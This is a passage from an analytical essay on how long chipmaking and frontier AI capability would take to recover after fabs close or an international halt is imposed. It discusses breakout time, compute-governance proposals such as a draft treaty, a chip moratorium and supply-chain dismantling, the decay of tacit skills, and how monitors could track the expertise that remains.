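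Fabs take longer to replace. John VerWey of CSET calculated in 2021 that American fabs begun in the 2010s took an average of 918 days from the start of construction to production. TSMC's Arizona fab took about three and a half years. Chipmakers would also all want the same machines at once. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, estimate that TSMC has half of ASML's machines. If that means half of the roughly 300 EUV machines ASML has sold, replacing them at the recent rate of about 50 a year would take three years of ASML's entire output. If Taiwan's engineers were available to run the new fabs, replacing the lost capacity would probably take three to six years.

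Evacuating TSMC's engineers would be difficult. The company had about 73,000 staff when Yadav and Reason wrote, so the pair considered moving only those whose skills nobody else had, probably to Japan or South Korea. Someone would have to identify these people during a war, Taiwan would have to hold out long enough for them to leave, and they might not want to return afterwards. Identifying them may be harder than it sounds, because the Soviet and American weapons scientists whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed badly underestimated how much they relied on colleagues.

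A fairly small group might be enough to start rebuilding chipmaking capability. TSMC sent more than 500 people to help set up its first Arizona fab. At that rate, 5,000 evacuees could help set up ten, although the Arizona group could also ask colleagues in Taiwan for help.

Estimated recovery times are much longer if both fabs and engineers are lost. In ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, a 2022 interview, Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association said new fabs would take "a few years, at least". He said that without Taiwan's engineers to run them, the industry would be at least a decade behind, and retraining such a workforce would be "a generational effort". ChinaTalk's introduction suggests that world production could fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

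These are opinions, and Breckenfeld's employer represents American chip companies, which had campaigned for subsidies to build fabs in the United States. The opinions also predate TSMC's production in Arizona and the Rapidus prototype. Hassan Khan, the other guest, expected many of the foreign suppliers' staff in Taiwan to leave and take their expertise to fabs elsewhere. Samsung and Intel would also still have their own engineers. But Samsung's long struggle with yield shows how hard it is to match TSMC, so recovery would probably take five to ten years.

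A conqueror who captured the fabs intact would gain little from them. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* doubts that China could win the cooperation of TSMC's staff, and expects the main effect to be that everyone loses Taiwan's output. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the captured companies could not even maintain their equipment without American and allied toolmakers. That is probably too strong for older machines, since YMTC kept producing after it lost most of its American support. It is more convincing for EUV machines, which only ASML can service.

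### Fabs and toolmakers close everywhere

If every fab and toolmaker closed and frontier training also stopped, several million H100-equivalents would still exist after ten years. Building an equally good model would then take about as long as if only training had stopped, plus perhaps a year to collect and repair the hardware. After twenty years, developers might have too few chips for a large model and need to wait for new ones, though older types of chip would probably be enough. Yadav and Reason suggest that training on these might cost 10 to 20 times as much, or less.

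Returning to the old pace would require leading-edge chips, which would mean rebuilding the toolmakers first. ASML took eight years to get from a one-watt light source to one that factories could use. A second attempt with ASML's records, some old machines and some of its former staff might take four to eight years, including time to re-establish suppliers such as Zeiss. The fabs would then need another three or four years to install the machines and raise the yield, if they had prepared the rest of the process in the meantime. Together these steps would take seven to twelve years, but something would surely go wrong in such a long chain of companies, so eight to fifteen is a better range. If Anyone Builds It gives a similar estimate of over a decade.

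A twenty-year closure would do more than twice the damage of a ten-year one. An engineer who was 35 at the closure would be 55, and most of those who had led the work would have retired or died. The seals and mirrors in stored machines would have degraded. Recovery might then take nearly as long as the original development, which for ASML took 18 years from the first working prototype to the first commercial chips.

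A closure as complete as this is unlikely, because almost everything with a plug or a battery contains chips. Insurance Journal reports that industries using chips directly account for nearly $6 trillion of the world's output. Governments would more likely close only the most advanced fabs and keep older ones open. Many engineers would then stay in practice and suppliers would stay in business, so recovery from a ten-year closure might take five to ten years instead of eight to fifteen.

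### If a state spent far more

A determined government could beat some of these estimates. The Manhattan Project made plutonium pits in far less time than Los Alamos took when it restarted production. A rich state could build several fabs at once, try rival designs for a light source, and pay any salary. It could also accept poor yields that would bankrupt a company.

Money helps most with training models, since more computing power can make up for some lost skill. It helps least with work that has to be done one step at a time, such as full-length experiments in a fab. Bad management can also waste money, as it did in the Soviet biological weapons programme.

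Huawei is a more recent example. It has had years of support from a government that badly wants it to succeed, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that it will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. The figure could fall even if Huawei's output rose, because Nvidia is growing so fast. Export controls are part of the reason Huawei is so far behind, but it has not yet been able to get around them, even with that support. A crash programme might cut the minimum recovery time after a ten-year closure from eight years to about six, but probably not to three.

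### If no experts were left

Experienced people helped in nearly every recovery in the first table. The Fogbank workers came closest to succeeding without such help, but they were reviving one material at one plant. An EUV machine depends on skills at hundreds of companies, so people trying to build one again would have to solve many such problems, some of them only after solving others.

This objection matters little for a ten-year closure, since most of the people would still be of working age. It matters much more after twenty years, and is the main reason that range extends to 25. ASML's 18 years may not be a safe upper limit either. Its engineers had no earlier EUV experts to learn from, but they worked in a thriving lithography industry, with suppliers who already made lenses, lasers and precise stages for older machines. If those trades had closed too, a new team would have to revive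 them first. And if the closure lasted for the two generations that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind, nobody who had made an advanced chip would be left to advise the new team.

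## What this means for controlling AI through chips

Most plans for a halt would control AI by controlling chips, an approach researchers call compute governance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for choosing chips over algorithms, data or finished models. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs big buildings and a lot of electricity. Governments can keep advanced chips from a buyer because few companies make them. Inspectors can count the chips and the calculations they do, which gives a rough idea of how capable a model could be. An algorithm or a file of weights is much harder to find, and anyone who has it can copy it.

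Chips are a good point of control only while they are hard to make. If a country could build its own chip industry in two years, a halt would be fragile no matter how well inspectors tracked the existing chips.

### Breakout time

A halt can survive cheating if other countries can stop the cheat in time. Breakout time is how long a state or group would need to reach a forbidden capability once it began in earnest. In rough terms, a halt needs

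B > D + R

B is the breakout time, D is how long other countries take to detect the attempt, and R is how long they take to agree on a response and make it work. If detection takes a year and the response takes two, a breakout time of two years is too short and one of eight years is ample. If a country openly withdraws from the agreement, D is close to zero, but the others still need time to respond.

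After a ten-year closure of fabs, toolmakers and frontier training, the world might need 8 to 15 years to regain its earlier pace of progress, but a state with enough old chips might match the best pre-closure model in one to four years. So closing the fabs gives a long breakout time only if governments also destroy or control the existing chips.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists about 400 questions. They include how long breakout time needs to be, how governments could lengthen it, and how long China or North Korea would take to make a chip as good as Nvidia's H100 from various starting points. The agenda leaves these three questions open.

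Another of its questions is whether human experts are a key point of control. Barnett and Scher suggest steering researchers away from dangerous work, and perhaps changing immigration rules to draw them to countries that have joined a halt. They add that AI may at some point make most of these experts unnecessary. The cases of dispersal suggest that the answer differs between AI and chipmaking. A few dozen experienced people can start a frontier AI company, so governments would have to watch individuals. In chipmaking they could watch companies instead, because the work needs thousands of people at many companies.

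### What the proposals would do to skilled people

The institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would keep most chips and fabs in use. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic calculations AI chips perform, and require approval for runs above 10^22. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored data centre. Owners of smaller clusters could do little large-scale training, because even 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the banned level.

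Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the fab to the data centre. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could sell chips to one another fairly freely, but selling chipmaking equipment would require American and Chinese consent. The two countries could also cap yearly production to stop any member from building up enough capacity for what the draft calls "rapid breakout".

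The treaty would restrict research too, including work on better training methods, more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. Members could not fund, publish or teach research that the technical body had banned. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do such work, and monitor where they lived and who employed them.

Under these terms, fab engineers would stay in practice and ASML would keep servicing its machines. The people who develop new chipmaking processes would have much less to do, and teams that train frontier models would have to stop. The ban on teaching comes closest to deliberate uninvention because it would leave the training teams without successors.

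The institute's researchers also considered a stricter option, in which governments would decommission the chips and the supply chain. They think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. But they expect monitoring to work, and doubt that a longer breakout time is worth losing the use of all AI chips.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, describe a simpler plan, a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. They think it could delay dangerous AI by decades, possibly without any controls on existing chips or research. Rival states could check compliance themselves, because advanced fabs are too big and expensive to hide easily.

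The AI researcher David Krueger went further in 2026, proposing to dismantle the compute supply chain, including the advanced chips themselves. Governments would compensate the companies and buy back any chips they had missed. He argues mainly that this would avoid a choice between uncontrolled AI and mass surveillance. Someone would still have to watch people from the industry, but not the general public, in case they set up again in secret.

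| Proposal | Existing AI chips | Chip factories | Skills most likely to fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Stay in use, under monitoring | Stay open, under monitoring | Frontier training, development of new chip processes |
| Production moratorium | Stay in use, perhaps with monitoring | Stop making AI chips | Making the most advanced chips |
| Dismantling | Governments remove them | The most advanced ones close | Advanced chipmaking, toolmaking and large-scale training |

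Krueger's case rests partly on tacit knowledge. He argues that no single TSMC employee knows how to make the company's chips, only the whole team does, and that this is why Chinese industrial espionage against TSMC has failed. SMIC's progress under Liang Mong-song suggests that departing staff can take a good deal of knowledge with them, but Liang joined a company with working fabs, and after a worldwide closure there would be no such company to join. Krueger's argument is therefore stronger for a worldwide closure than for keeping TSMC's knowledge out of China today.

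He is less clear about which factories would close. He would accept undoing about a decade of progress in AI hardware, and thinks consumers would hardly notice because phones and laptops have improved so little. But the same TSMC fabs make chips for phones and for AI. If governments kept slightly older fabs open for phones, many of the engineers would keep their skills, which would shorten the breakout time.

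### How fading skills would help a halt

A country that withdraws from a treaty can take back its data centres the same day, but it can't reassemble a team that broke up ten years earlier. Lost skill would therefore still help maintain a halt after inspections ended, when other protections would have failed. It would also make cheating easier to notice, because people relearning a process have to recruit, order parts and fail repeatedly.

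Governments would also have fewer people to watch. The draft treaty estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the money to build a frontier model. The main chip hardware companies employ about a million people. The draft suggests watching these companies rather than their employees, since a small group of chip engineers could not build a fab by themselves.

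The number of experts able to build dangerous AI would fall slowly at first. Many AI researchers are young, so few would retire in the first ten years. Their skills would fade mainly because they had stopped using them and their field had moved on or closed.

### What a halt would lose

Most supporters of a halt don't want it to be permanent. Barnett and colleagues want it to be reversible once AI is safe, and the draft treaty describes a cautious international project that might eventually resume development. If the whole chip industry closed for twenty years, such a project might need about another twenty to return to the old pace. The people who restarted the work would also be beginners, as likely as the makers of Fogbank to miss something important. If advanced AI is as dangerous as supporters of a halt believe, it would be especially unwise for inexperienced teams to build it.

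Inspectors would lose skill along with everyone else. Under the draft treaty, they would have to read training code, decide whether a method was on an approved list, and notice if a training run differed from what was declared. Someone who had never trained a large model would find this hard. Germany's nuclear regulator ran short of experts in much the same way.

Safety researchers would be in a similar position to bomb designers after testing stopped. They could study existing models and train small ones, and the treaty would let the technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations. But they would have no new frontier models to test their ideas on. Twenty years of experiments on the models of 2026 might bring the same diminishing returns as recalculating old nuclear tests. This would matter because one of the treaty's suggested conditions for ending the halt is a strong record of solving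 problems in AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

The experts who lost their jobs might also work for whoever paid them. The draft cites the centre that employed former Soviet weapons scientists as a precedent for paying such experts to do other work. Few of those scientists are known to have gone to hostile states, but AI needs smaller teams than weapons programmes did. If 1% of the 5,000 technical staff joined a secret project, those 50 experienced people would probably be enough to train a frontier model, though they would still need thousands of chips. The risk is greatest in the first few years, when their skills are fresh, so control of the chips matters most then.

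Paying all 5,000 people $500,000 a year would cost $2.5 billion, less than a third of what the United States spends a year to maintain its nuclear weapons without testing them. That seems cheap for a halt of this importance. The harder decision would be whether to pay them to stay in practice or to do something else.

### Keeping competence or erasing it

Nuclear disarmament involves the same choice. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) describes a spectrum based on how hard it would be for a state to rearm. At one end, a state takes its warheads apart but keeps the parts, the factories and the staff. At the other, it gives up every means of making weapons, and perhaps nuclear power as well. Ritchie accepts that no point on the spectrum guarantees permanence, because a determined enough state could probably rearm eventually.

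He also borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, people have stopped making or using a technology, but everything needed to resume is still there. In strong decline, the materials or the skilled people are gone, and the remaining pieces no longer work together. If governments wanted to be able to reverse a halt at short notice, they would have to keep AI in weak decline.

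Nuclear testing shows how difficult it is to preserve a capability that is not in use. In 1993 President Clinton ordered the Department of Energy to stay ready to test a weapon within two to three years. Staff at the Nevada test site ran exercises, and managers kept a list of retired experts they could call back. But a 2021 study by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which Ritchie cites, concluded that the United States would struggle to meet the deadline. The test teams had dispersed and much of the equipment was out of use. A former Los Alamos manager said that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". One analyst counted 15 specialties that a test needs, from drilling to nuclear chemistry.

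Ritchie concludes that a disarmed state could not easily keep a weapons industry permanently ready. If so, disarmament is more likely to last, but a halt would also be harder to reverse. The United States kept more skill in weapon physics than in testing, probably because it paid thousands of people to work on physics every day. Exercises and a list of retired staff were a poor substitute for that daily work.

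A reversible halt would therefore need some people to keep doing real work. An international team could train models below the permitted limit and run a small chip line under supervision. But that team would also be the quickest route to breakout, because its members could take their experience home. If each great power kept its own team instead, each would have a short breakout time.

During a halt, governments could keep inspectors, safety evaluators and engineers at older fabs in practice, while letting skill in large training runs and leading-edge chip processes fade. The people kept in practice would make the halt work and help the world restart safely, and they would be less useful to anyone trying to cheat. The two sets of skills would overlap, since a good safety evaluator knows a lot about training. For a halt of about ten years, this approach still seems better than trying to erase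 every skill, because most of the old experts could come back to teach. If the halt lasted forty years, governments would have to choose much more deliberately which skills to keep.

Ritchie also separates a state's capacity to rearm from its intention to. Fading skill reduces only the capacity. A government that still badly wanted powerful AI would start rebuilding the skill as soon as it thought it could get away with it, so a long halt would also need most governments to keep believing they were better off without powerful AI.

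### Better algorithms and old chips

The main objection to relying on lost chipmaking skill is that AI may need fewer chips every year. The draft treaty uses a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that first required 16 H100s would require less than one after three years, and inspectors would have to worry about home computers.

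The same estimate casts doubt on whether a production moratorium alone could delay dangerous AI by decades. If 9% of chips failed each year, 62% would be left after five years. But if algorithms tripled in efficiency each year, they would be 243 times as efficient by then, so the surviving chips could do about 150 times as much as the original stock could at the start. Even if 20% of chips failed each year, the survivors could do about 80 times as much.

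Researchers need computing power for experiments, so progress would probably slow without new chips, though nobody knows by how much. Dispersing the researchers would slow it further. Barnett and Scher suggest that secret groups might find it harder to make progress over time if new ideas became harder to find or public knowledge fell far behind what companies knew privately. But a single discovery could make up for several years of slower progress. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

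A long halt therefore depends at least as much on research skill fading as on chipmaking skill fading. This is a problem for supporters of a halt, because research skill is probably easier to recover. Small teams can rebuild it from papers, code and old models, and they can do much of the work in secret.

Open models make it harder to control AI through chips. Ansari points out that nobody can recall a model's weights once a company has released them. A secret group could use such a model as a research assistant, or improve it with a small fraction of the computation used to train it. Training may also become harder to detect. Ansari cites start-ups that trained models of up to ten billion weights on computers spread across continents, though it is unclear whether this method can scale to frontier models.

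Meters built into chips could help inspectors by counting calculations. Ansari cites an estimate that they need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to spread widely enough. On that estimate, they would not be common before late 2031. China wants working chips from its own EUV machine before then. If it gets them, and they lead to large-scale production, governments would lose control of who makes the chips before meters were common.

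### Whether export controls teach rivals

Export controls may slow a rival now but make it more capable later. Ansari says the controls work only while a few companies make the chips. Critics fear that the controls themselves spread production, because a country that can't buy chips or chipmaking tools has to learn to make them.

YMTC fits this account because it turned to Chinese toolmakers after the American rule of October 2022. Huawei fits less well because it still produces very little AI computing power compared with Nvidia. China also wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so nobody can say how much of its progress the controls caused. The controls have most likely reduced China's output of AI chips for some years while giving Chinese companies more practice with Chinese tools.

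That trade may be worth making for a short halt, but it is worse for a long one, because a second group of companies would have the skills and a closure would have to include them too. To avoid this, the draft treaty would let members buy and make chips under supervision. A country that joined would then have less reason to build a separate industry, provided it trusted the United States and China not to cut it off.

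### Sabotage instead of agreement

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could restrain AI without a treaty. They think states can sabotage a rival's AI project fairly easily, so none would dare to bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Critics doubt that sabotage could deny AI to a determined state for long. Estimates based on the loss of hardware suggest a delay of roughly one to five years. The state could replace lost hardware, pool its surviving chips in one project and partly compensate with better algorithms. These estimates assume that the state would keep racing after an attack, whereas deterrence is meant to persuade it not to start racing.

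Sabotage is also a poor way to make skills fade. It would damage equipment but leave most of the engineers, suppliers and records in place, and give the government a strong reason to fund them. A state under attack would probably move its work somewhere better protected, where other countries would see less of it. Barnett and Scher think deterrence through the threat of sabotage is stable only while rivals can see each other's projects clearly, and they rate the risk of war as high. An agreed closure would remove more of the skill and carry less risk of war, but unlike sabotage, it would require rivals to trust each other.

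### What a monitor could track

Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to watching for new fabs, confirming that a fab has shut down, or tracking where key researchers are and who employs them. They think inspecting working fabs and controlling equipment would take more development. Most of these checks would show whether someone was breaking a halt. To estimate breakout time, a monitor would also need to know how much skill was left.

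The monitor could start by counting the staff in each specialty separately. A country with 10,000 chip engineers and nobody who can maintain an EUV light source is further from breakout than one would guess from the total. The monitor should also record how recently people had done the work, and with whom. Fifty people from the same former AI laboratory deserve more attention if they all take jobs at one obscure company than if they scatter.

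Changes in hiring might give the earliest warning. Recruiters for China's EUV project were approaching ASML's staff by 2020, about five years before the prototype was ready. A monitor in regular touch with retired ASML engineers might have noticed. But some of the recruits worked under false names, so employment records alone would not be enough. Tracking engineers also intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong, and governments could misuse it. Pensions or grants that required an annual interview would provide much of the same information with people's consent.

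Tool servicing is easier to watch because few companies do it. ASML's engineers already write reports on each shift's problems, and orders for spare parts show roughly how hard a machine is working. If a factory asks for less help while its output stays the same, its staff have probably learned to do the repairs, or someone else is helping. Either would shorten the country's breakout time. A factory that orders more parts without declaring more output might be making unreported chips.

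A monitor could also count how many people are learning each trade. Weapons designers took about five years to become useful, so a rise in the number of trainees could give several years' warning of a rise in skill. The warning would be much shorter in AI.

Inspectors could also measure algorithmic progress in the training runs that the treaty still allowed, by comparing how much computation different teams needed to reach the same score. If the amount fell tenfold in five years, algorithms would be improving by about 58% a year, and the research ban would be slowing progress but not stopping it. The draft treaty would already let inspectors see the code and data for medium-sized runs, and an unapproved method would be evidence of banned research.

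All these measures are indirect. A supervised team could test breakout time more directly by trying to retrain an old model from its records or restart a closed production line while the monitor timed the work. The result would be far better evidence than a headcount, but each trial would restore some of the skill that the halt was meant to let fade among the team's members.
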